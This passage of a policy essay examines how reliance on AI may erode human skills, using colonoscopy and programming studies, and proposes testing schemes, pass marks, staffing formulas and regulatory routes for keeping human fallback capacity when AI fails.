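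Much of the fall came from a few doctors. The five female doctors' detection rate fell from 37.5 to 22.4 percent, while the 14 male doctors' rate fell by only 2.9 percentage points, which could easily be chance. Rates also fell the most at the clinics where they had started highest. Budzyń and colleagues acknowledged that this could be regression to the mean, the tendency of unusually good results to be followed by more ordinary ones.

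In December 2025, three of the researchers replied to letters about the study. They said it was meant to generate hypotheses and called for trials to determine whether the effect was real. I think that is a fair description of the evidence. The AI could well have made the doctors less attentive, but a before-and-after comparison can't establish that when so many other things also changed.

### What later studies found

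A Norwegian trial with a stronger design found no lasting loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. They counted patients with at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more, which is quicker than counting patients with adenomas because no laboratory has to examine the tissue.

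| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The only significant change was that the inexperienced doctors improved while they had the AI. For the experienced doctors, the confidence interval includes a lasting fall of up to about five percentage points, so the trial doesn't rule out a modest loss of skill.

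The two studies don't necessarily conflict. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days when the researchers measured their unaided work, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the effect may disappear once the AI is gone. If so, it is more a lapse of attention than skill decay, but it still matters because a doctor whose software fails mid-procedure has no time to readjust.

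Researchers in Japan found no sign of deskilling over three years in which doctors worked both with and without AI. Henry and East (2026), in *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy*, noted that the doctors found invasive cancer in 1.8 percent of patients without the software and only 0.7 percent with it. They suggested that the AI distracts doctors with trivial growths. The Japanese team answered in *Reply to Henry and East* that there were only 47 such cancers, and that differences between the patients more likely explained the gap. The cancers averaged 20 millimetres across, so it is hard to see how software that marks small polyps would make a doctor overlook them.

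### Skills that people never acquire

People who learn a job with AI may never learn to do it unaided. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, tested this at the AI company Anthropic with 52 programmers who had never used Trio, a code library for running several operations at once. They had 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio, and half of them, chosen at random, could use an AI assistant that could write the whole solution. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

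The AI group averaged 50 percent on the quiz and the group without AI averaged 67 percent, according to InfoQ (2026). The gap was widest on questions about debugging (finding and fixing errors in code). Programmers without AI had run into more errors during the tasks, a median of three compared with one, and had to resolve them alone, which probably taught them how the library worked. The AI group did not finish significantly faster.

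How people used the AI seemed to matter. Four programmers who just had it write the code averaged 39 percent on the quiz, while seven who asked it only about concepts averaged 65 percent, almost as much as the group without AI. These groups are tiny. The programmers also chose their own approach, so the more curious ones may have learned more anyway.

The experiment lasted about an hour and covered one library, so it can't show what happens over a career. It also used an old assistant that answered questions in a chat window. Shen and Tamkin expected AI agents, which need less human involvement, to impair learning more.

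Trainee endoscopists have not shown the same problem so far. The inexperienced Norwegian doctors did no worse after losing the AI than before they had it. In Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, doctors who had trained with AI later scored better on quality measures than those who had trained without it, though the study covered only six doctors. An endoscopist using the software still has to handle the camera and look at the bowel, whereas a programmer can hand the whole task to AI.

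Employers are worried too. In a survey by the consultancy BCG, half of the 70 senior executives said they were already seeing skills decline in their organisations.

### Defining the unaided task

For colonoscopy, the task could be to withdraw the camera with the AI off, expose the whole lining of the bowel, and find every polyp that needs removing. It should include sessile serrated lesions, flat growths that can also become cancerous. The Polish researchers left these out of their detection rate. Two Israeli gastroenterologists, Levartovsky and Kopylov, argued in a letter about the study that AI does little to help doctors find them, so doctors need this skill even when the software is working.

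The adenoma detection rate alone is a poor definition of the task. A doctor gets full credit for finding one tiny adenoma, even if they miss a large one further along. Henry and East warn that doctors can game the rate, and that it may stop predicting cancer if AI raises it by finding mostly tiny growths. A test should therefore give more weight to large and advanced growths.

The test should also cover cases where the AI is on but not working properly. The Asiana pilots didn't realise that their autothrottle had stopped controlling the speed, and an endoscopist might not realise that the software had stopped marking polyps. An examiner could show doctors a procedure in which the markings stop halfway through, and record whether they notice and whether they still find the remaining polyps.

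### Why a doctor's own patients can't provide the test

The obvious test is to switch off the AI for a while and compare the doctor's detection rate with an earlier one. The trouble is that chance affects the rate so much. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a real fall from p₁ to p₂, with a 5 percent risk of a false alarm, the number of procedures needed in each period is approximately:

n = [1.96√(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.842√(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₁ − p₂)²

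Here p̄ is the average of the two rates. For the Polish fall, p₁ is 0.284, p₂ is 0.224 and p̄ is 0.254:

n = (1.207 + 0.517)² / 0.0036 ≈ 825

Judging one doctor therefore takes about 825 unaided procedures before the suspected fall and another 825 after it. The entire Polish study, with 19 doctors, had only 795 before and 648 after.

Those doctors averaged 42 eligible procedures each in the three months before the AI was introduced. At that rate, a doctor would need almost five years to reach 825. They also did screening procedures, which the study didn't count, but even a doctor who did 400 unaided procedures a year would need about two years for each period. The busiest doctor in the Norwegian trial did 892 colonoscopies across all three phases. According to Calafiore (2026), in *AI lifts adenoma detection across all skill levels*, a study of American veterans' hospitals covered more than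 334,000 colonoscopies by 816 doctors, or about 410 each.

Smaller samples can be misleading. One experienced Norwegian doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres in 13 of 91 patients before using AI and in 13 of 47 afterwards. The rate nearly doubled, but the samples are too small to conclude that the doctor had become twice as good. Among the 13 doctors, the rate fell for six, rose for five and stayed about the same for two, which is roughly what we would expect if nobody's skill had changed.

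Comparing doctors with a fixed standard instead of their own past results would reduce the number of procedures needed to about 424. But it would also penalise doctors with younger patients. In the Polish study, doctors found adenomas in 35.6 percent of patients aged 60 or over and 14.8 percent of younger ones, so a mediocre doctor with older patients could easily outscore an excellent one with younger patients.

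### Using recorded cases

Recordings of real procedures solve both problems, much like the PERFORMS test cases for British mammogram readers. Every doctor sees the same patients, and the examiner can include far more adenomas than the doctor would meet in ordinary work.

Suppose that 35.5 percent of patients have an adenoma. A doctor who finds an adenoma in 28.4 percent of all patients is then detecting 80 percent of the patients who have one, and a doctor who finds an adenoma in 22.4 percent is detecting 63 percent of them. If every recording in the test contains an adenoma, the examiner can look for a fall from 80 to 63 percent, which is much easier to detect than a fall from 28.4 to 22.4 percent.

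| Comparison | Number needed |
|---|---|
| Real patients, compared with the doctor's earlier rate | 825 procedures in each period |
| Real patients, compared with a fixed standard | 424 procedures |
| Recorded adenomas, compared with the doctor's earlier score | 111 recordings in each test |
| Recorded adenomas, compared with a fixed standard | 50 recordings |

The 35.5 percent is only an illustration, and the true figure depends on the patients. But recordings have a large advantage under any reasonable assumption.

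The examiner would need to include recordings without an adenoma, or doctors could pass by reporting an adenoma every time. With 50 recordings of each kind, at 30 seconds each, the test would take 50 minutes.

However, a doctor watching a recording sees only what somebody else's camera exposed, so the test can't show whether he or she would have looked behind a fold of the bowel or washed off a patch that hid a polyp. It can't show whether the doctor would have hurried either, because the recording sets the pace. Doctors also know that half the recordings contain an adenoma, which probably makes them more alert than they are late on a busy afternoon.

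A simulator or a physical model of the bowel could test how well the doctor handles the camera. An experienced endoscopist could also watch a few real procedures and grade how thoroughly the doctor inspects the lining. That is too few procedures to estimate a detection rate but may be enough to spot poor technique.

Hospitals could still use real patients to monitor whole departments. Ten doctors who each did 300 colonoscopies a year, half of them unaided, would reach 825 unaided procedures in less than seven months. In a letter with the same title as the Polish study, *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) recommended auditing performance with and without AI separately. If a department's unaided rate fell while its doctors still passed the recorded test, it would have reason to suspect haste or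 inattention rather than lost skill.

### Setting the pass mark

The pass mark has to be lower than the performance the regulator wants, because a doctor's score depends partly on chance. If doctors had to find 40 of the 50 adenomas, a doctor who finds 80 percent on average would fail almost half the time. With a pass mark of 35, that doctor would fail only about 3 percent of the time, while a doctor whose average had dropped to 63 percent would fail about four times out of five.

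The 80 percent standard should be based on evidence. The organisers could give the recordings to endoscopists who work without AI and whose patients rarely develop cancer between examinations, then see how they score. A standard based on the average score of current doctors would be less useful, because it would fall if everyone's unaided skill declined.

### Choosing the interval and the examiners

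Nobody knows how often endoscopists need testing. The detection rate in the Polish study fell within about three months, but the Norwegian trial found no lasting loss, and there are no reliable figures for applying the exponential decay model to this skill. Yearly testing would be a reasonable start.

Doctors could take the test in monthly parts. Ten recordings a month, five of them with an adenoma, would take five minutes and add up to 60 adenomas over a year. Spreading the test out would make it harder to cram for, and a steady decline might show up before the year was over. The clinic would have to supervise the sessions, since a doctor at home could run the recordings through AI software.

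A professional society would be better placed to run the test than the hospital, which has a reason to pass its own staff, or the company that sells the AI, which might choose polyps its software finds easily. Doctors most need to practise on the ones it misses. Laboratory results would settle which growths were adenomas, and a panel of endoscopists could check that each one was visible in the recording. The society would also need a large, changing pool of recordings, because doctors would soon recognise a fixed set.

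### What should happen to a doctor who fails

Since a few good doctors would fail by chance, anybody who failed should take a second test with new recordings before facing any penalty. A doctor with 80 percent ability would fail both tests only about one time in a thousand. But about a third of the doctors whose ability had dropped to 63 percent would pass one of the two tests.

A doctor who failed both could keep working with the AI on but could do unaided procedures only under supervision until retraining and passing. This protects patients and keeps an experienced endoscopist on the rota. But someone who works only with AI may become more dependent on it, so the retraining should have a deadline. A doctor who still couldn't pass should not be allowed to do colonoscopies at all, because the software can fail during any procedure and doesn't mark everything.

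The organisers should also keep every score, so that they notice if a doctor repeatedly fails, retrains and barely passes. The Colgan captain showed this pattern, and it went unnoticed.

### Practising on real patients

Several doctors who wrote to the journal about the Polish study recommended regular practice with the AI off. During that practice, endoscopists might miss some adenomas that the software would have found.

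The size of that risk depends on how much the AI helps. After AI was introduced, the Polish doctors found adenomas in 25.3 percent of procedures with it and 22.4 percent without it, a difference of 2.9 percentage points. Budzyń and colleagues also cite a meta-analysis of 20 randomised trials with an average difference of 8.1 points. A doctor who did 30 of 300 yearly procedures without AI would miss adenomas in between one and two and a half more patients a year than if they had used AI for all 300.

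Most of those adenomas would be very small. *Human-machine collaboration in colorectal cancer screening* describes a meta-analysis of 28 trials in which AI cut the share of missed adenomas by 55 percent, mainly by finding tiny ones. Hsu, Kuo and colleagues (2026) found in *Computer-Assisted Colonoscopy in High–Adenoma Detection Rate Settings in a High-Risk Population* that AI added little for doctors in Taiwan who already had high detection rates. No randomised trial has yet shown that AI-assisted colonoscopy prevents cancers or deaths, according to *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer*. The software also leads doctors to remove more harmless polyps, which carries a small risk.

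Even so, practice on patients is hard to justify purely as protection against software failures. Suppose the AI is unavailable for 1 percent of procedures, or three a year, and practice prevents the entire six-point fall in unaided detection. That would spare about 0.2 patients a year a missed adenoma, far fewer than would have one missed because of the practice.

The case for practising without AI is stronger if such practice also makes doctors better when they use AI. The Polish doctors found adenomas in 25.3 percent of colonoscopies with AI, compared with 28.4 percent before they ever used it, although this difference could be chance. Nobody has measured whether practice improves detection with AI, but if it raised the rate in the other 270 procedures by 0.3 to 0.9 percentage points, doctors would find as many extra adenomas as they missed while practising.

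Switching off the AI may not be enough to preserve skill, however. The Polish doctors did 47 percent of their procedures unaided after the software arrived, far more practice than any hospital is likely to schedule, and their unaided detection rate still fell. If AI caused that fall, doctors need more than time without it. They might benefit from finding out what they missed, which they don't learn from ordinary unaided work.

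A safer form of practice would provide that feedback. The AI could run on a second screen that only a nurse can see, and the nurse would speak up if the doctor moved past a marked growth. The patient would get most of the benefit of the software, and the clinic would have a record of what the doctor missed. Doctors might search less carefully if they knew the nurse would catch their mistakes. Budzyń and colleagues cite an experiment with mammograms in which doctors detected less when they expected AI support. But a less careful search is a smaller problem than sending patients home with adenomas. Doctors could do the rest of their practice on recordings, where nobody can be harmed.

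Until there is better evidence, hospitals should rely mainly on recordings and hidden AI. If they schedule unaided procedures, they should ask patients for consent and exclude those at high risk, such as people with blood in their stool. The Polish trial did not need patients' consent, partly because colonoscopy was routine care both with and without AI. That reasoning will be harder to defend if trials show that the AI prevents cancer.

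### Applying the test to programming

Recorded cases would also work well for testing programmers. An examiner could give programmers a faulty program and see whether they can find and fix the error without AI. Students did a similar exercise with deliberately faulty AI code in *When AI Is Wrong on Purpose* (2026) and reported that it gave them practice in reading, tracing and repairing programs. Companies have plenty of old errors to use as cases, and a computer can check whether each repair works.

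Unaided practice is also much easier to justify, because it takes time but doesn't put patients at risk. An American telecommunications company is introducing a yearly event where teams build software without AI for three days, according to BCG. Three days a year is not much practice, but the company can see what its teams produce without AI.

The task is harder to define for programmers than for endoscopists, who all examine the same organ. Programmers use different languages, and their tools change every few years. "Unaided" is also ambiguous, since programmers relied on web searches and automatic error checks long before current AI. In the survey behind *Perceived Differences in Activity and Experience* (2026), programmers reported that with AI they searched documentation much less and stepped through code line by line less. They also reported losing track more often of what their code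 was supposed to do. A test should cover these skills, since programmers are getting less practice at them. The most useful task would probably be an urgent repair to a system the programmer is responsible for, because most other programming can wait until the AI is working again.

Supervision would need more care than in a clinic. In Shen and Tamkin's pilot studies, 35 percent of the programmers in one group who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway. After the researchers gave stricter warnings, about 25 percent of the next group still did. The problem stopped only when the researchers switched to another recruitment platform and recorded people's screens. Those programmers had little to lose by cheating or failing, but people whose jobs depended on the result would have a much stronger reason to cheat.

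The consequence of failing is the step that transfers least to other jobs. A hospital can restrict which procedures a doctor performs, but most programmers have no licence, and nobody outside their company keeps a record of what they are allowed to do. An employer could still take someone who failed off the emergency rota for a payment system or a power station until they had retrained, but another employer could hire them for the same work without knowing about the test.

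## Whether an authority could require this across many sectors

Unlike a programmer, a pilot who fails a test can't avoid the consequences by moving to another large American airline, because all of those airlines must follow the same rule. Five conditions make the pilots' mandate workable, and few other occupations meet all five.

Pilots hold personal licences, which the FAA can revoke. Their task has clear limits and agreed standards, such as how far the aircraft may stray from its altitude. They can practise most emergencies in a realistic simulator. Examiners grade them to the FAA's standard, regardless of what the airline prefers. The same regulator governs all competing airlines, so none can undercut the others by skipping the training.

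Even aviation doesn't meet these conditions perfectly, since some examiners work for the airline whose pilots they test. But most work that people now share with AI is much further from meeting them.

### Where other occupations fall short

| Work | Revocable personal licence | Bounded task and agreed standard | Realistic simulator | Independent examiner | One regulator for all competitors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
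| US airline flying | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes, for US airlines |
| Medicine | Yes | For some procedures | For some procedures | Yes | Not in the US |
| Law | Yes | Partly | Mock cases | Yes | Not in the US |
| Bank lending | Usually not | Partly | Old applications | Possibly | For banks, but not all lenders |
| Software | No | For some repairs | Yes, copies of real systems | No | No |
| General office work | No | No | Rarely | No | No |

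Medicine comes closest to aviation, because professional boards already examine doctors, who can lose their licences. Colonoscopy is narrow enough to test with recorded cases, but general practice isn't, because a doctor might use AI to write notes, suggest diagnoses and check prescriptions in one appointment. An authority would have to pick the few tasks in which an AI failure could hurt a patient before anyone fixed it. In the United States, it would also have to persuade the states, which license doctors separately.

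Lawyers can lose their licences too, and an examiner could ask them to find the relevant cases without AI. Grading the argument they build on those cases is harder, because good lawyers disagree about which argument is best. The need is also weaker, because most legal work can wait a day or two for the AI to come back, unless there is a hearing the next morning.

In bank lending, examiners could test loan officers on old applications and compare their decisions with whether the borrowers repaid. But a bank never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid, so those applications have no known correct answer. Most loan officers have no personal licence to lose, so a regulator would have to act against the bank.

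Software failures are easy to simulate, since a company can copy a real system and break the copy. But programmers are not licensed, and their competitors may be in another country. A rule could realistically cover only the people who maintain critical systems.

General office work meets almost none of the conditions. A manager might use AI for a budget and a letter of dismissal on the same day. Even within one industry, experienced professionals often disagree about which tasks they can safely hand over to AI, according to LSE's *Banking AI gains without hollowing workforce capabilities*, and which tasks are safe to hand over changes with the technology. A law covering every office would have to let employers choose the task to be tested, and many would choose an easy one.

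A regulator can work around some of these gaps. If workers have no licence, it can penalise the employer instead, as happens with electricity grids, and if there is no simulator, it can use recorded cases. But the task has to be defined, or an examiner has nothing to grade.

### Four ways to impose the requirement

| Route | Legal power | Cost | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licensing bodies | Can stop a person from working | Test design and fees, paid largely by members | Licensed occupations |
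| Sector regulators with a common standard | Can penalise firms and sometimes individuals | Moderate, because they already inspect | Transport, energy, finance, health and similar sectors |
| A general AI law | Can fine companies | Low for record-keeping, high for real tests | Nearly all AI use, but in general terms |
| Insurers and public buyers | Can refuse cover or a contract | Low for the state, with firms paying the rest | Firms that need the cover or the contract |

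Licensing bodies have the most power over individual workers and the most experience of examining them. A medical board could add a section taken without AI to an exam it already gives. But the members who pay for these bodies often help to run them, and may not welcome another test. Licensing bodies also cannot make a hospital give its doctors time to practise working without AI.

Sector regulators can require that time. They also know which failures are dangerous in their industry, which the drafters of a general law would not. A common standard would save each regulator from starting from scratch. It could require a named group of people to take a test with the AI off at a fixed interval, with every score recorded and a consequence for failing. Each regulator could then set the task and the pass mark. ICAO's aviation standards work in a similar way.

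Gan and Gan (2026), in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*, offer a possible core for such a standard. Li Gan is an economist at Texas A&M University, and Eric Gan works at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They suggest that organisations whose staff check AI-assisted work could adopt three elements of the American rules for reactor operators: a minimum amount of unaided checking, a periodic unaided test on cases with known answers, and supervised work for anyone who falls below the minimum. They would base the minimum on the share of errors people must be able to catch, which is better than counting shifts, as the reactor rule does.

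A general AI law would reach the most workplaces. *The Silent Cost of Artificial Intelligence Assistance* (2026) proposes three requirements that inspectors could audit. Developers of high-risk systems would have to document how a person can take back control. Companies using those systems would have to monitor and report how capable their operators remain over time. After an accident, investigators would have to examine whether the operator had a real chance to take over before blaming the nearest person. The reporting duty would go further than the EU AI Act, but it sets no minimum level of capability, so a company could report a decline every year and still comply.

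Insurers could reach software firms and offices that no sector regulator covers. In principle, they would charge less to a firm whose staff can manage without AI. *Insuring the Fallback* (2026) argues that selling more AI liability insurance won't by itself produce this discount. Unless insurers inspect what people practise, they can't tell a firm that has preserved its skills from one that hasn't. If they also charge every firm in a class the same premium, a careful firm pays for practice but gets no discount. The argument is theoretical, but it fits auditors' finding that few airlines tracked autopilot use.

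Public buyers are better placed to require this because they know what service they are buying. A government department that pays a contractor to process benefit claims could require the contractor to process them for a day without AI, and could end the contract if the contractor failed. The condition would cover only that contractor, and small firms might stop bidding.

Sector regulators working to a common standard look like the best of the four routes. They would not cover most offices, but few offices do work that is both urgent and dangerous to get wrong. Insurers and public buyers could cover some of the offices left out.

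### Testing the firm instead of the person

An authority could also test whether the whole organisation can keep working, as financial regulators already do for computer failures. The European Union's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied to banks, insurers and other financial firms since January 2025. Firms must test, at least once a year, their continuity plans for the computer systems that support all their functions. All but the smallest firms must include a switch to their backup systems in these tests.

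Shelby (2026), a computer scientist at Oxford, points out in *The AI Resilience Gap* that AI supporting a financial service already falls under DORA and similar British rules. He argues that firms check whether their AI is fair and accurate but often neglect what happens when it is unavailable. He accepts human oversight as a safeguard only if the firm has enough staff who can still do the work without AI and who rehearse it often. He calls a fallback "fictional" if the manual process has deteriorated or the firm has closed it down.

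Detailed standards that the European Union adopted in 2024 come close to letting a supervisor make a bank run for a day without its AI. Continuity tests must include ways to verify that staff can respond adequately. Firms must consider scenarios including the failure of a technology supplier, a drop in a service's quality to an unacceptable level, and the loss of a critical number of staff.

But a bank may respond to the loss of its AI by switching to another system. When it tests that switch, it must show that critical functions can run "for a sufficient period of time", but the rules don't specify a number of hours or require people to do the work. The bank must report any weaknesses to its own management. DORA specifically requires central securities depositories, which keep the records of who owns shares and bonds, to send their test results to the authorities.

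A stricter rule could fill these gaps for critical functions. The supervisor would choose the date without telling the staff, and the firm would have to complete a stated minimum of work over a full day with its normal rota. To protect customers, the AI could keep handling the real cases while staff worked through copies. The test would cause some delay in the staff's usual work, but nobody would lose a loan or a payment because of it.

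*Proving human fallback before AI runs the system*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, makes a similar case for petrochemical plants. It warns that a plant could keep its emergency shutdown equipment but lose the practical ability to run safely for 24 to 72 hours without AI. The post acknowledges that no industry-wide studies have measured this risk. A plant that has to shut down whenever its AI fails has a much less useful fallback than readers of its manuals might expect.

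### Hospital exercises for computer outages

Hospitals have more experience of going back to paper. *Resilienz gegen IT-Angriffe an Kliniken* (Pfenninger, Schmidt and colleagues, 2023) describes an exercise at Ulm University Hospital in Germany in May 2022. The hospital simulated the first 72 hours after a ransomware attack, in which criminals lock an organisation's data and demand payment. The radiology department, pharmacy, laboratory and data centre took part, while managers handled reports from the rest of the hospital. Only one or two people from each area knew the plan.

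The organisers estimated that departments would fall to between a quarter and a third of their normal capacity. The blood bank, which still worked mostly on paper, did best. Participants graded the existing preparations at the equivalent of 34 percent.

The hospital gained most from the eight months of preparation, during which the share of its units with an emergency plan for a computer failure rose from 1.7 percent to 86.7 percent. An authority might therefore get much of the benefit by announcing a test, before anyone switches anything off. But the organisers compressed the 72 hours into three, so staff didn't have to work through a second night or a three-day backlog.

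A real shutdown can be an even milder test. *Strategy for scheduled downtime of hospital information system utilizing third-party applications* describes a hospital with 1,936 inpatients that turned off its information system for about 90 minutes from 2 a.m., after warning every department. Staff issued 22 prescriptions through an emergency program. The backup evidently worked, but the night shift had little to do and could still use a computer. *Digital Twin–Based Virtual Hospital Platform for IT Outage Disaster Response Training* describes training at Yongin Severance Hospital in South Korea, where staff treated seven simulated patients after the records system failed. They also kept some computer support, since the network and the internal messaging system still worked.

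American hospitals that treat Medicare patients must train staff for emergencies and test their plans, under federal rules reproduced in ASPR TRACIE's *Hospital (and Transplant Program) Requirements*. They hold two exercises a year, but they can rehearse a flood or a mass casualty event instead of a computer failure. *Contingency Planning* (2025), a more specific checklist from ONC, the federal office for health information technology, recommends paper forms and staff who are "trained and tested" on outages. Hospitals use it to assess themselves, and it has no legal force. Without regular rehearsal, staff can easily forget what to do. *When is digital documentation at its best?* reports that Swedish operating-theatre nurses were unsure how to proceed if their digital records stopped working.

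### Twenty people and a fifth of the work

Workers can all pass individual tests of unaided skill and still be too few to do the work without AI. Suppose an insurer's claims department once employed 100 people. AI now does 80 percent of the work, and the 20 remaining staff do the rest. Even if all 20 pass the test, they can complete only about a fifth of the normal work when the AI fails. They might manage somewhat more if the AI's cases are easier than their own, or less if lack of practice has slowed them.

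Airlines don't have this problem, because every aircraft carries its full crew whether or not the autopilot is working. They already pay those pilots, so the FAA's rule only had to add training, costing at most about $1,000 per pilot a year. A claims department, by contrast, would have to pay for people it doesn't otherwise need.

How many it needs depends on how much of the work is urgent:

staff needed = N × u / (s × a)

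N is the number of people who could do all the work without AI, u is the share of the work that is urgent, s is people's unaided speed as a fraction of their past speed, and a is the share of staff on duty. If N is 100, 15 percent of claims are urgent, people work at 75 percent of their old speed and 80 percent of staff are on duty, the department needs 100 × 0.15 / (0.75 × 0.80) = 25 people. It has 20, so some urgent claims will wait even though all 20 passed the test.

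| Urgent share | Speed | Share on duty | Staff needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 100% | 100% | 15 |
| 15% | 75% | 80% | 25 |
| 15% | 50% | 80% | 38 |
| 50% | 75% | 80% | 84 |

In the last case, the department would need more than four times its present staff, which would cancel most of the savings from AI. A second automated system or an agreement to borrow staff would make more sense. But if little of the work is urgent, a few extra people may be enough.

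A timed test would at least show how fast staff work, which an untimed one would miss. Testing the whole department would also show who was available. *Human Resilience in the AI Era* (2025) notes that the person best able to help in an emergency may be busy elsewhere. Shelby gives the example of a bank that uses an AI assistant for customer queries and keeps a contact centre as its backup. The bank will be tempted to cut the centre's staff until the centre can no longer take over, and no individual's test score would show this. A regulator therefore needs to test both individuals and whole departments, since a fully staffed department can also be incompetent.

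### If the AI is better than the person

Many people object that a human fallback will be worse. In a simulation by Gan and Gan, an organisation with an automated checker catches 99.3 percent of errors while the checker works. Because the checker is so good, the organisation stops giving its staff routine practice, and they catch only 21.5 percent of errors when it first fails. A review that misses nearly four errors in five may be worse than no review, because customers will assume that somebody competent has checked the work. It might be safer for the organisation to close until the AI is back.

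This is a good reason not to require human fallback everywhere. Gan and Gan accept that an organisation may need few or no human reserves if it can safely delay the work or suspend the service. But an ambulance service can't suspend its service. When the AI is unavailable for work like that, the relevant comparison is between a trained person and an untrained one. In the same simulation, an organisation with a weaker checker keeps its staff in practice, and they catch 75 percent of errors when the checker fails.

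People can also work more cautiously during an outage. They then catch more errors but also flag more sound cases as suspicious. If the poorly practised staff flag 20 percent of sound cases instead of 5 percent, they catch 50.6 percent of the errors. These percentages come from assumed values and don't describe any real workplace. An ambulance service could work this way by sending a crew whenever its staff were in doubt, for as long as it had enough crews.

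### A second AI as the backup

A second AI could take over all the work at once, while 20 people can do only a fifth of it. Its performance doesn't decline through lack of practice, and it costs little when idle. If the two systems fail independently, they will rarely fail at the same time.

Figures from the network-testing company Ookla give a rough idea of how rarely two AI services fail on the same day. Advanced Television's *AI risk surface has shifted* (2026) reports the days on which American users' complaints about a service exceeded ten times its median. The total across ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Copilot rose from six in the first quarter of 2025 to 51 in the first quarter of 2026. Claude had 39 of the 51 and ChatGPT had two. If these two services' bad days were independent, they would have coincided on about 90 × (39/90) × (2/90) = 0.9 days in the quarter. Most of the 51 bad days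 probably involved partial failures. Some of the rise may reflect growth, because a service with many more users will get more complaints even if it is no less reliable.

But failures aren't always independent. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI all had outages on 3 September 2026, Kelly (2026) reported in *AI is increasingly becoming operational infrastructure rather than a productivity add-on*. Two AI tools may depend on the same cloud company or office software. Microsoft's cloud office services went down worldwide for about a day on 12 November 2026, according to Roda in *When nobody checks the work*. Nobody has linked that outage to AI, but a firm that reached both of its AI tools through those services could have lost access to both. Two models may also make the same mistake, and then switching between them doesn't help.

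For most firms, a second AI is still a better first backup than people. A regulator should accept it if the firm proves in a live test that the second AI runs on separate infrastructure and does the work well. People would then be the backup for the urgent part of the work, in case both AI systems fail or an attacker takes down the firm's own network.

### Who pays for the practice

Practicing without AI reduces output a lot when AI makes people much more productive. In the claims department, 20 people using AI do the work that used to take 100. On a day without AI, they do only the work of 20, so the department loses 80 percent of that day's output.

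| Days without AI | Output lost over a year of 250 working days |
|---|---|
| One a year | 0.3% |
| One a quarter | 1.3% |
| One a week | 16% |

Some published models call for some of the more expensive practice in this table. *The enrichment paradox* (2026) simulates people working with highly capable AI. In the simulation, one AI-free day a week left them with 92 percent more skill than they would otherwise have had, but this was an increase from only 0.159 to 0.305 on the model's scale. The paper also compares its policy to FAA alerts that it says recommend manual flying in cruise, although pilots normally have to use the autopilot in that phase of flight.

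*The Institutional Window* (2026) suggests that radiologists would have to read more than nine cases in ten without decisive help from AI to keep their unaided skill. At that point, a hospital would have little reason to buy the AI. The paper calculates the necessary share as

h = γ / (φπ + γ)

where γ is how fast people lose skill, φ is how fast they gain it from a case the AI gets wrong, and π is how often the AI fails. If φ and γ are equal and the AI fails in one case in ten, h is 1/1.1, or 91 percent. As the AI improves, people have to do even more of the work themselves.

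The basic formula assumes that people learn only from cases the AI would have got wrong. The paper also considers learning from checking correct answers. If people learn half as fast from those, the share falls to 1/(0.1 + 0.45 + 1), or 65 percent. That is still far too much for most employers, but practice doesn't have to use ordinary cases. Pilots don't wait for a real stall to practise recovering from one, and radiologists could likewise practise on a small set of difficult scans.

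The harder part of this objection is that a firm that pays for practice will lose business to one that doesn't, especially if customers bear most of the harm from an outage. In Gan and Gan's simulation, a firm with a fairly good checker keeps enough skill to catch 50 percent of errors when the checker fails if the firm bears all the harm from the errors it misses, but only 23 percent if it bears 30 percent of the harm. These incentives are the best economic argument for a mandate that binds all competitors.

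A firm could meet the mandate and still benefit from AI. In the simulation, requiring the firm with the best checker to be able to catch at least half of all errors during an outage raises its total costs by about 15 percent, but they are still a third lower than they would be with the fairly good checker.

### Staff who never learned the work

Retraining can refresh an old skill, but people hired after their employer adopted AI may never have had it. Testing them would mean asking employers to teach a job that barely exists any more. New recruits would fail more often than their older colleagues, so employers might stop hiring them, and nobody would be able to pass once the older staff retired.

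LSE notes that early-career staff gain the most from hands-on practice, so they also lose the most by skipping it. Exempting them from the requirement would only postpone the loss of skill until the last experienced person left. *Human Resilience in the AI Era* suggests giving less experienced workers periodic unaided tasks to find out whether AI is helping them learn or hiding a lack of skill. Poor results should carry no penalty at first, so that recruits have time to improve.

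A rule could require a minimum number of qualified people on each shift, chosen from those who want the extra training and pay, instead of requiring everyone to qualify. Employers would then have to plan for departures. Suppose a department needs ten qualified people, loses 10 percent of them each year and takes four years to train a replacement. If nobody is in training now, it must start with 10/0.9³, or about 14, to have ten left in the fourth year. The calculation follows a formula in Gan and Gan, who use it to show that promising to retrain people later doesn't make up for having too few qualified people now.

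Some employers will no longer be able to teach the work at a reasonable cost. For services with no possible fallback, Shelby advises planning for an exit and making the AI easier to replace, which is more honest than naming a fallback team that can't do the job.

### Outages that come at the worst time

Scheduled tests can also overstate how ready people are for an outage, because outages may not come at random and people may be least prepared when the AI fails. A long period without trouble gives them little practice. The change that breaks the AI may also bring unfamiliar cases, and an attacker would deliberately choose the worst moment. In Gan and Gan's simulation, the organisation with the best checker misses 8.8 percent of errors on average over a long period, but 78.5 percent at the start of an outage that follows a long trouble-free period.

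Random, unannounced tests deal with part of this, particularly if they use new kinds of cases and sometimes take place after months without problems. The pass mark should apply to performance in the first hour, since staff can perform dangerously badly at the start and still have a good average. Some tests should also leave the AI on but make it gradually less accurate. Shelby warns that AI often fails this way while every system appears to be working, and staff who don't notice will never start the fallback.

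Unannounced tests help less against a deliberate attack. Gan and Gan acknowledge that an attacker could choose a kind of error nobody had tested for, or produce more errors than people could inspect. An organisation that faces this threat needs someone with the authority to stop the work, and should also rehearse the decision to stop.
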